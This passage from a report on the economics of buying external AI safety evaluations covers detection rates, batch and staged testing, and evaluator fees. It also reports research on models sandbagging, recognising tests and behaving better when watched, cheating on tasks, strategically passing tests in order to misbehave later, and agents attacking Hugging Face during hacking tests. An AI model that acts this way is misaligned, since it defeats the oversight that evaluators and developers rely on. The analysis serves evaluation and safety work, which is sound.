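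A developer should also ask for both error rates at the same cut-off, since an evaluator can catch every unsafe model by flagging everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports both for a method that detects deliberate underperformance by looking for patterns of answers that an ordinary model would be unlikely to give. At a cut-off that flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the method caught 10 of 11 runs with targeted underperformance but only 2 of 11 with uniform underperformance, presumably because the latter look like runs of an ordinary weaker model. In the example, the first detection rate would give a peak value of $7.3m and the second $0.7m. A developer that considers the two kinds of underperformance equally likely should use the average detection rate, about 55%.

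Estimates of a test's accuracy from small samples are very uncertain. If an evaluator makes 10 catches out of 11, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. An evaluator that has tested 20 sound models without a false alarm could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 14%. For a developer at 5%, the difference between a false alarm rate of 0 and one of 14% is worth about $1.3m.

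The most useful evidence of the test's accuracy would come from a blind trial on a mixture of sound and faulty models, with faults of the kind the developer fears. The evaluator should have had the same access and time in the trial as it will have in the real evaluation. If the evaluator has no such record, the developer can calculate the test's value at a pessimistic and an optimistic detection rate, and see whether it would buy the test in both cases.

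### Access and time

An evaluator's record will overstate its detection rate if it had more access in the trial than the developer will provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels that the developer and the evaluator could use to agree on access in advance.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information it receives | Suggested use |
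|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it and read its answers and reasoning, including in versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train it further, and see how probable it considered each possible word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, especially if the release depends on the result |

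An evaluator limited to asking a model questions and reading its answers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues describe such methods as unreliable for finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers. Training the model further can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. More access can also reduce false alarms, because the evaluator can repeat a surprising result and learn more about its context.

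Time matters for similar reasons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems. They rarely have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Giving evaluators more information also helps little if they don't have time to read it.

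Large developers often limit access to protect their secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, describes developers restricting access out of security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need. A small developer may have less to protect, and if it holds its model's weights, it can offer AL3 access to the model itself. But it can't supply the internal test reports that AL2 and AL3 also require, because it has none. A developer that builds on another company's model and reaches it only over the internet may be unable to offer more than AL1.

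Deeper access only helps an evaluator that can use it. In the AuditBench experiments, tools for examining a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The best results came from tools that did not require access to the model's internals. Before providing AL3 access, a developer should ask what the evaluator would do with it.

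### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models.

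A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator therefore can't rule this out by searching the model's answers for remarks about being tested.

Recognising a test lowers the detection rate only if the model then behaves better than it would in real use, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes giving Claude models a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If an evaluator ran such a task ten times and flagged any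 cheating, a fall from 34% to 7% would cut its chance of catching the model from 98% to 52%, assuming the runs were independent.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But suspicion doesn't seem to have changed the outcome systematically. In one episode the model reasoned that the right response to the test might be to refuse, but then carried out the unsafe instruction. Experiments that change a model's awareness directly are better evidence of cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced that behaviour.

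In the worst case, the evaluation produces no answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, another forum post, names the evaluator as Apollo Research. An inconclusive report does not help the developer decide whether to release the model, so a developer should ask how likely that outcome is before buying.

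More tests may not solve the problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study a model that might be trying to get through testing so that it can misbehave afterwards. In the paper's example, the developer initially puts the chance that the model has bad aims at 50%, and releases the model only if it behaves well in all 1,000 tests. If a bad model misbehaved at random 1% of the time, a clean record would cut that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

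A model that always knows when it is being tested can behave perfectly until release, so a clean record leaves the chance that it is unsafe at 50%. If it can never tell, its best plan is to misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests but limits the harm it can do. If it can sometimes tell, the result depends on where the clues appear. When real use often contains a clue that no test could imitate, the model can behave well until it sees one, and more tests of the same kind won't expose it. Kovařík and colleagues stress that these results come from simplified models, and that researchers should check the assumptions against real systems.

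A developer can ask the evaluator to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and to report the difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving out this kind of information. The company had reported that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also weaken its awareness of a test and see how it then behaves. Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as a reason outside evaluators need deeper access.

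Suppose limited access, a short deadline and the model's recognition that it is being tested together reduce the detection rate in the running example from 0.8 to 0.5. The peak value of the test falls from $6.3m to $3.6m. For the developer with a starting risk of 5%, the value falls from $2.65m to $1.3m, which is still more than the price. At a starting risk of 30%, the test becomes worthless because a pass no longer lowers the risk enough to justify a release. A developer at 30% that still assumed a detection rate of 0.8 would release after a pass, and would lose $7.2m on average by doing so.

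## Choosing how much testing to buy at different starting risk estimates

A developer can buy more than one test, and the best number depends heavily on how risky it thinks the model is. In the running example, with tests at $0.5m each, the developer should buy three if it sees a 5% chance that its model is unsafe, five if it sees a 50% chance, and none at 1% or 90%.

These numbers come from the model, with its invented payoffs, and assume that the developer orders all the tests at once and that the tests are independent. Independence means that if one test misses a fault, the next still has its usual 80% chance of catching it. Real evaluations are often far from independent, which can greatly reduce the best number of tests to order.

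### Updating on several results

With several results, odds are easier to work with than probabilities. A 5% risk is odds of 1 to 19 that the model is unsafe. An unsafe model is eight times as likely as a safe one to be flagged (0.8 against 0.1), so each flag multiplies the odds by 8. A safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass, so each pass divides the odds by 4.5. The order of the results makes no difference. After *k* flags in *n* tests, the odds are

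*p* / (1 − *p*) × 8ᵏ × (2/9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The developer should release the model if the odds are below 1 to 9, which is equivalent to the 10% threshold. A developer that starts with a 5% risk estimate and orders three tests could see four outcomes.

| Flags out of three | Chance of this outcome | Updated risk estimate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 0.06% | Release |
| 1 | 23.6% | 2.0% | Release |
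| 2 | 4.5% | 42.8% | Hold back |
| 3 | 2.7% | 96.4% | Hold back |

So the developer releases the model unless at least two tests flag it. An unsafe model gets two or more flags 89.6% of the time, and a safe one 2.8% of the time. The batch therefore works like a single, better test with those two rates, and its value under the single-test formula is $3.77m. After subtracting the $1.5m price, the developer gains $2.27m, compared with $2.15m if it buys one test.

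### How the best order changes with the starting risk

Repeating this calculation for every batch size gives the best order at each starting risk.

| Starting risk | Value of one test | Best number of tests | Value of that batch | Value minus price | Release the model if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| 2% | $0.46m | 2 | $1.05m | $0.05m | At least one test passes it |
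| 5% | $2.65m | 3 | $3.77m | $2.27m | At most one test flags it |
| 10% | $6.3m | 3 | $7.81m | $6.31m | At most one test flags it |
| 30% | $0.9m | 4 | $5.90m | $3.90m | At most one test flags it |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | $4.29m | $1.79m | At most one test flags it |
| 60% | 0 | 3 | $2.48m | $0.98m | No test flags it |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

The developer should buy no tests when its starting risk estimate is very low or very high, because enough tests to change its decision would cost more than even perfect information is worth. At 1%, one flag would not stop the release, so the developer would need at least two tests. These cost $1m, while perfect information would be worth only $0.9m. At 90%, the developer would need three passes in a row before it could release the model, which would cost $1.5m for information worth at most $1m. Buying a batch makes sense at starting risks between about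 1.9% and 72%, whereas the upper limit for a single test was 31.5%. At 60%, a single test was worthless, but the developer should buy a batch of three.

Developers well above the 10% risk threshold buy the most tests, although tests are worth most to a developer at the threshold. At 10%, one result is enough to decide whether to release, and further tests only correct errors in the first. A developer at 50% needs two passes before it can consider a release. If it orders three tests, it can release only if the model passes all of them, and 27% of safe models would fail at least one. With five tests, it can release a model despite one flag, so it releases 92% of safe models and only 0.7% of unsafe ones.

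At 50%, though, five tests beat three by only about $5,000, far less than any realistic error in the inputs, so three is the better choice for a developer short of time or money. The best number changes unevenly as the starting risk rises. It is two at 2%, one at 3% and three at 5%, because small changes in the starting risk can alter which combinations of flags and passes justify a release.

### When a small order is worth nothing

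The value of a batch doesn't grow steadily with its size.

| Number of tests | Value at a starting risk of 5% | Value at a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.65m | 0 |
| 2 | $2.79m | $2.25m |
| 3 | $3.77m | $3.29m |
| 4 | $3.88m | $3.51m |
| 5 | $4.16m | $4.29m |
| 6 | $4.27m | $4.36m |

At a starting risk of 50%, one pass lowers the risk to 18%, which is still too high for a release, so one test is worth nothing. Two passes lower it to 4.7%, so two tests are worth $2.25m. A developer that considered only the first test would buy none and miss that value. Similarly, at 5%, a developer might stop at one test because the second adds only $0.14m, and miss the $0.98m that the third adds. A split result from two tests leaves the risk at 8.6%, so the developer releases the model anyway, whereas a third test would break the tie. The safe method is to compare the total value of each batch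 size.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified the general problem in a 1984 paper, *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. They gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If information is ever to be useful, its marginal value must then rise for a while as the buyer acquires more. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that buyers do not buy small quantities of information and that their demand jumps when the price changes, according to Chade and Schlee's *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001).

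The running example shows why. Suppose a weak test flags 11% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A flag would raise a 5% risk to only about 5.5%, and the developer would still release the model. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, a single test is worth nothing to this developer unless its detection rate exceeds 21%. For a developer who starts at 50%, the detection rate must exceed 90%. That developer can therefore get a useful answer by ordering more tests or by finding a better one.

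The theorem doesn't apply to every buyer or every kind of test. One exception is a buyer with no preference between its options, because even weak evidence changes its choice. A developer whose starting risk estimate is exactly 10% is in this position, and the weak test is worth $90,000 to it. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which the value of information rises in proportion to its quality from the start.

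Another exception is a test that rarely finds anything but is conclusive when it does. Suppose a brief red-teaming exercise has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak in an unsafe model and never reports one that isn't real. It is worth $0.45m to a developer whose starting risk estimate is 5%. An exercise half as likely to succeed would be worth half as much, so even a very small one has some value. For a developer starting at 50%, the exercise is worthless because the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. Even finding nothing would lower its risk estimate only to 47%. A short search for faults can therefore help a developer that is about to release, but not a developer that needs evidence of safety first.

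Chade and Schlee's conditions rule out both exceptions by requiring that the buyer's best choice change smoothly with its beliefs and that information not arrive too quickly at the start. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information alone that guarantees zero marginal value, whatever the buyer's preferences.

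The value of a small amount of testing also depends on how one measures information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures it by how far the buyer can expect its beliefs to move, and assumes that the buyer gets the most useful signal of any given size. The first small amount then always has a positive value, because the buyer can take it as a small chance of a decisive result. If the buyer instead gets the least useful signal of that size, small amounts are almost always worthless. Developers buying standard evaluations usually can't tailor the signal to their own decision, so they should expect to need some minimum amount of testing before it is useful.

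How much testing to buy also depends on the kind of decision the developer faces. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, study a buyer that picks a number, such as how much to produce, and whose loss grows with the square of its error. For several common types of signal, each additional signal is worth less to this buyer than the one before. In one of their examples, if the buyer starts with as much information as one signal provides, the first signal halves its expected loss, the second removes another sixth of the original loss and the third another twelfth. A developer deciding how many customers to admit to a trial may be in this position. If so, it can keep buying tests until the next one is not worth its price. That rule isn't reliable for a developer choosing only between releasing a model and holding it back.

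Free testing can remove the obstacle of a minimum order. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* argues that a promise of free information later can lead a buyer to acquire more information than it otherwise would. If a government institute offers the developer at 50% one free test, adding a paid test is worth $2.25m, whereas a single paid test without the free one is worth nothing.

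### How the order responds to price

In *The demand for information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2008) modeled demand for a buyer with two possible states, two actions and a smoothly adjustable amount of information. The marginal value of information rises and then falls as the buyer orders more. At high prices the buyer orders nothing. As the price drops, demand first responds strongly and later hardly at all. Demand also depends on the buyer's beliefs. It is zero at the extremes and rises to a single peak in between. The working-paper version, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), places this peak where the buyer is most uncertain. The running example fits this, with its largest orders at starting risks of around 40% to 50%.

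The example also shows that demand starts suddenly. The developer at 50% buys nothing if tests cost more than $1.125m each. Just below that price it buys two, and it never buys exactly one. It moves to three at about $1.04m and to five at about $0.50m. According to the working paper, the least that a buyer spends on information, if it buys any, averages more than 2.5% of what is at stake. If the stakes here are the $100m between the best and worst outcomes, 2.5% is $2.5m. The developer's smallest purchase would cost up to $2.25m, which is close. The paper's results are exact for continuous information and approximate for many weak signals. The example uses a few strong signals, so its demand moves in larger steps.

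When tests are cheap, another result gives a useful guide. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, consider a batch of *n* independent signals, as here, and ask how quickly its value approaches that of perfect information. They rate each signal by a single number, which they call its efficiency index. For the test in the example, it is the smallest value that

0.8ᵗ × 0.1¹⁻ᵗ + 0.2ᵗ × 0.9¹⁻ᵗ

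takes for any *t* between 0 and 1. That value is about 0.71, so once the batch is large, each further test removes roughly 29% of the remaining shortfall. A lower index means a better test.

Each additional test is worth a roughly constant fraction of the one before, so the number worth buying grows only logarithmically as the price falls. With an index of 0.71, halving the price should eventually add about two tests. For the developer at 10%, the best order is three tests at $0.5m each, four at $0.25m, six at $0.125m and eight at $62,500. The exact formula in Moscarini and Smith excludes tests with only two possible results, so here it describes the trend better than the individual numbers. They also found that, at low prices, buyers order fewer tests when the tests are more informative, so a developer that finds a more accurate evaluator should expect to need fewer tests from it.

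### Buying in stages

A developer that orders four tests at once pays for all four, even if the first two would have been enough to decide. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain raised the same objection to fixed test plans for ordnance. He argued that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was clearly better or worse. According to *A Problem that stumped Milton Friedman*, Friedman and his fellow analyst Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem and passed it to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (reprinted 1992), Wald developed a method for deciding after each observation whether to continue testing.

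In its simplest form, the method has two cut-offs, one for each answer. The tester keeps making observations until the evidence for one answer reaches its cut-off, then accepts that answer. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, added the cost of sampling and the losses from choosing wrongly. They solved the case that applies here, with two actions and a fixed price per observation. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* describes their method as backward induction, which means working out the best choice at the last stage and then reasoning back to the first.

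In the running example, the same method puts the cut-offs at just under 1% and about 89%. The developer should release the model if its risk estimate is below the lower cut-off, shelve it if the estimate is above the upper one, and buy another test if it is in between.

Suppose a developer starts with a risk estimate of 30% and the first test comes back clean. The estimate falls to 8.7%, which is below the 10% release threshold, but that threshold applies only once testing has ended. The developer should test again, because releasing now would earn only $1.3m on average and a second test is worth $5.3m. If the second test is also clean, the estimate falls to 2.1%, and a third test is still just worth its price. A third clean result lowers the estimate to 0.5%, and the developer should then stop testing and release the model. If the first two tests both flag the model, the estimate rises to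 96% and the developer should shelve it.

Staged buying leaves the developer about $4.8m better off on average, compared with $3.9m for a batch of four, and uses an average of 3.5 tests. It also widens the range of starting risk estimates at which testing is worth buying. A developer with a starting estimate of 1% shouldn't buy a batch of any size, but it gains about $0.04m by buying one test and continuing only if the model is flagged. It has an 89% chance of being able to stop after that first test.

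The value of the next test depends on the results so far. For the developer that starts at 5%, a pass lowers the risk estimate to 1.2%, where another test has no value, while a flag raises it to 30%, where another test is worth $0.9m. Similarly, people in Vaccari's example first receive a weak signal for free, and will pay much more for a stronger one if the free signal contradicts their starting view. A flag is therefore often a reason to spend more on testing. But the developer must count every result, because if it kept buying tests until one passed and ignored the earlier flags, it would eventually release almost any unsafe model.

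Testing in stages takes longer than testing in a batch. The staged plan for the developer at 30% needs an average of 2.5 more rounds, so its advantage disappears if each extra round costs more than about $0.36m in delay. Moscarini and Smith mention their own theoretical result that also supports buying in a batch: a buyer that discounts the future and pays a constant price per signal does best to buy all its signals at once.

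A compromise is to order two tests and agree a price for more. The developer with a 30% starting risk estimate releases the model if both tests pass it and shelves it if both flag it. There is a 22% chance that the tests disagree, in which case the developer orders five more. This plan is worth about $4.1m on average after paying for the tests. If a second round costs $0.4m in delay, the average falls to about $4.05m, which is still better than the batch of four.

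### Looking for rare failures

So far, "test" has meant a whole evaluation that ends in a pass or a flag. Some evaluations instead run many short trials to estimate how often a model fails, for example by giving dangerous instructions in response to an ordinary question. A developer needs a different calculation to decide how many trials to buy.

If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in *N* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is just under 5%. So if an evaluator runs 3,000 trials and sees no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, which is known as the rule of three. If the evaluator sees one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

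The developer should base the number of trials on the highest failure rate it can tolerate. Suppose a launch would earn $10m before the cost of failures, the model will handle a million requests, and each failure costs $10,000. The launch would break even at 1,000 failures, a rate of 0.1%, so 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that it won't lose money. If each failure cost $10m, a single one would cancel the gain. The developer would then need to show a rate below one in a million, which takes about three million trials without a failure. For failures that rare and costly, it should spend its money on preventing them or limiting the damage.

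The bound also depends on how the evaluator chooses the trials. If it writes 30 questions and asks each in 100 slightly different ways, and the model handles all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 trials provide no more information than 30 would. The upper limit is then about 10%, not 0.1%. Trials that resemble ordinary use also provide little evidence about what an attacker could do, because an attacker looks for the one request in a million that works.

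Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from a simple model that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small. An AI that behaves strategically might do damage that the evaluator doesn't notice or mistakes for an honest error. Finding no failures then shows only that failures the evaluator can recognise are rare.

### Tests that share a blind spot

The same difficulty affects whole evaluations. An evaluator that repeats its work with the same methods may miss the same fault every time. The high value of the batches above depends on a second test having an independent 80% chance of catching what the first one missed.

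Suppose that a fifth of unsafe models have a fault that the evaluator's methods can't detect, so its test flags them at the same 10% rate as safe models. It flags 97.5% of the other unsafe models. The test still catches 80% of all unsafe models and flags 10% of safe ones, so a single test is worth the same as before, but the best amounts of testing to buy are very different.

| Starting risk | Best order if tests are independent | Value minus price | Best order if tests share the blind spot | Value minus price |
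|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | $2.27m | 2 | $2.34m |
| 10% | 3 | $6.31m | 1 | $5.80m |
| 30% | 4 | $3.90m | 1 | $0.40m |
| 50% | 5 | $1.79m | 0 | 0 |

At a starting risk estimate of 50%, no number of repeat tests would justify releasing the model. Even after a thousand tests had ruled out every fault the evaluator could detect, the chance of a hidden one would be about 17%, which is still too high. At 30%, a developer that wrongly assumes the tests are independent would order four for $2m, but they would be worth only $1.5m.

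The developer that starts at 5% is hardly affected, because its main problem is false alarms, and repeating the test still filters those out if they happen at random. The developer even does slightly better than before, because the evaluator is very reliable on the faults it can see. Repeating a test is useful for checking a surprising flag but much less useful for confirming a pass.

Results in Moscarini and Smith help explain the difference. When there are more than two possible states, the two that are hardest to tell apart determine how fast the value of a large batch of tests approaches that of perfect information. Here those states are a safe model and a model with a hidden fault. The evaluator's test can't tell them apart at all, so its value stays well below that of perfect information however many times it is repeated.

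A second evaluator may catch faults that the first misses. Suppose it has the same overall error rates, but the faults it misses are unrelated to those the first misses. For a developer with a starting risk estimate of 30%, adding one test from this evaluator raises the value of testing by $3.69m, compared with $0.38m for a repeat by the first evaluator. For a developer at 50%, one test from each is worth $2.25m, while two from the same evaluator are worth nothing. It can therefore make sense to pay a new evaluator more than the first would charge for a repeat.

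A second evaluator may have the same blind spots as the first if both use the same public tasks, have the same limited access or rely on the same tools. If the model can recognise any test and behaves well whenever it does, every outside evaluator that tests it in the same way could miss the same danger.

The developer can ask both evaluators to examine the same set of models with planted faults and count how many they both miss. If each misses 20% and their errors are unrelated, they should both miss about 4%. In the example, the first evaluator would miss 16% both times if it tested twice. For a developer with a starting risk estimate of 30% that releases only if both evaluators pass the model, each percentage point increase in the share they both miss lowers the value of the pair by $0.27m. For a developer with a starting estimate of 50%, the pair is worthless if they both miss more than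 9%.

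## What evaluations cost and how evaluators charge

The calculations so far use an invented price of $0.5m for every test. But evaluators have some costs only once per model, so a second evaluation of the same model should be cheaper than the first. Some well-known evaluators charge developers no fee, although they accept free use of the models.

### Where the money goes

Staff time is the most obvious cost, but a single job can take little of it. METR's *Updates* describes two reviews of the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. At an assumed $2,000 a day for a specialist, including overheads, the first review would have cost $30,000 in staff time and the second $60,000.

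Those sums exclude earlier work on methods. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risk and monitoring) could use about $5m in 2026. An evaluator that relies on fees has to recover this kind of spending from its customers, on top of the cost of each job.

The need for outside experts depends on the danger being tested. Software can often score a hacking task by checking whether the model got into the system, but judging a model's advice on growing a virus takes someone with laboratory experience. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as one of the company's evaluators. The cost of experts rises with the number of scenarios, because someone has to write each one and read the answers.

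The cost of model use also rises with the amount of testing, and it can easily become the largest expense. At $10 per million tokens, 200 attempts at a hacking task would cost $20,000 with the UK institute's original budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, and $200,000 with its later budget of 100 million.

Using AI models can be a large expense in an investigation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study what its AI agents had done when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while being tested on hacking tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 of API credits, which are prepaid use of a model. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages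 and files, far too much for three people to read.

The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Even if they had all worked full time for the four weeks between their arrival and publication, their time would have cost about $120,000 at $2,000 a day each, less than a third of the value of the credits. Their time and the credits together come to $520,000, close to the price in the running example, though investigating an incident is a different job from testing a model before release.

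Credits can cost a developer much less than their face value. If a company spends 30 cents on computing for every dollar of model use it sells, $400,000 of credits costs it $120,000, unless it is short of computing power and has to turn paying customers away. A small developer that builds on another company's model, however, has to buy the credits at the going rate or ask that company to donate them.

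Security is mostly a fixed cost, because an evaluator needs somewhere safe to keep unreleased models and confidential documents however many tests it runs. It can avoid part of this cost by working on the developer's premises, as the three researchers did. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists stronger security controls as one of the advantages of this arrangement. Weak security can also be expensive. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026 and used up $600,000 of credits, and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR didn't have to pay because a developer had given it the credits for free. Developers that give out credits can limit such losses by setting a spending limit on each key.

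The last item is negotiating access. The two sides have to agree what the evaluator may see, how it will store it and what it may publish, which takes managers' and lawyers' time before testing begins. Negotiations can continue during the work. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they went back once to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and run more experiments, and again because the transcripts they had received were incomplete. They also had to agree with OpenAI on how to describe what it had removed from the published report.

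The following invented breakdown shows how the $0.5m in the running example might divide between these items, and what another evaluation of the same model might cost.

| Item | First evaluation | Each further evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $200,000 (100 days) | $80,000 (40 days) |
| Domain experts | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Model use | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Secure facilities | $80,000 | 0 |
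| Negotiating access | $100,000 | 0 |
| Total | $500,000 | $200,000 |

When repeat tests are cheaper, it is worth ordering more of them. If every test costs $0.5m, the developer with a starting risk estimate of 10% does best to order three. If the first costs $0.5m and each additional test costs $0.2m, it does best to order six, although ordering four would leave it only about $20,000 worse off.

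That result assumes the tests are independent. If an evaluator's tests share a blind spot, the discount is a poor reason to stay with that evaluator. In the earlier example of such an evaluator, a developer with a 30% starting risk estimate gained $0.38m from a repeat test and $3.69m from a test by a new evaluator with different blind spots. The repeat test costs $0.2m and the new evaluator's test costs $0.5m, so the net gains are $0.18m and $3.19m.

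### Evaluators that charge no fee

METR takes no money from AI companies. Donors pay for nearly all its work, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, a regulator. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71m in commitments in six months.

METR accepts free credits from the companies and describes the amounts as significant. The investigation at OpenAI followed these standard terms, with OpenAI paying no fee and supplying $400,000 of credits. OpenAI also let the researchers run the models at unusually high speed, and its staff collected data and answered questions at a busy time.

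A free evaluation still costs the developer staff time and model use. If these come to $0.1m, the test in the running example is worth having when the developer's starting risk estimate is between 1.5% and 33%, compared with 2.1% to 31.5% at the full price. The fee makes little difference to which developers should want the test, because the stakes in the example are much larger than the price.

The harder problem is getting a place in the queue. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR is struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for. METR's list of updates from January to early November 2026 includes eight published tests and reviews of particular companies' models or safety work, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. METR has good reason to choose those two because it exists to warn the public about the most advanced AI, but a small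 developer can't count on a METR evaluation when planning a launch.

Government institutes test models at public expense, and they too have concentrated on the most advanced ones. The developer still has to make the model available and explain it. Soon after OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models, Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* pointed out that regular discussion during testing would make the results more thorough but would require more time and money from both sides. A developer with no testers of its own would have to take an engineer off other work for those discussions.

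### Fees for a job, a day, a year or a finding

With a fixed project fee, the developer and evaluator agree on the work and the price in advance. This suits a question with clear limits, such as whether one version of a model sabotages its users' work, which is roughly what Anthropic hired Apollo Research to find out about Claude Opus 4. The developer knows its bill before it commits, so it can compare the fee with the value of the test. The evaluator bears the extra cost if the work takes longer than expected, and usually charges more to cover that risk.

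Project funding can also pay for developing tests rather than running them. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reports that Anthropic offered to fund outside groups to develop new evaluations. The size of such a grant doesn't indicate the price of testing a model, because building a test is a separate job and many developers can use the finished test.

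A day rate moves the risk of a long job to the developer. The investigation at OpenAI grew from two days on site to six. At $2,000 per person per day, the bill for three people would have grown from $12,000 to $36,000. The extra visits had to do with the data OpenAI supplied. Under a fixed fee, a developer in the same position might have received a report on incomplete data instead. A developer that pays by the day can save money by preparing its documents and access before the evaluator arrives, and it should agree a maximum number of days.

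A day rate rarely includes model use. In the OpenAI investigation, the credits were worth at least three times as much as the researchers' time, so a developer that looked only at the day rate would have badly underestimated the total cost. Developers should ask for an estimate of both researcher time and model use.

Subscriptions suit a model that changes often. The developer pays a regular fee, and the evaluator repeats a standard set of tests on each new version. If each repeat costs $40,000, monthly tests cost $480,000 a year, about as much as one full evaluation in the running example. They would catch a fault introduced by an update in May, which a single evaluation in January would miss. But a fixed set of tests finds only the faults it covers, and training the model on similar tasks makes the tests less informative over time. A subscription therefore works best after a fuller evaluation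 has established what to check.

Software companies commonly pay per finding, through "bug bounties" for outsiders who report security flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, on an October 2024 workshop, concluded that general-purpose AI did not yet have comparable incentives, legal protections and reporting systems. Some AI developers now offer bounties. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical dangers.

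A bounty is cheap for the developer because the developer usually doesn't have to pay it. If a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe and a thorough search would find the fault 80% of the time, there is a 4% chance of a payout. A $25,000 bounty then costs the developer $1,000 on average, enough to pay one specialist for half a day. For the average payout to cover a search costing $0.5m, the bounty would have to be $12.5m. Bounties therefore work best when many people can each try a few ideas quickly, as they can with jailbreaks. If nobody claims the money, the developer can't tell how thoroughly people searched.

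### Long contracts and the Accenture arrangement

Embedded evaluators may stay with a developer for months or years. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, would cost about $1m in staff time at $2,000 per person per day. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It says they should cover at least how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

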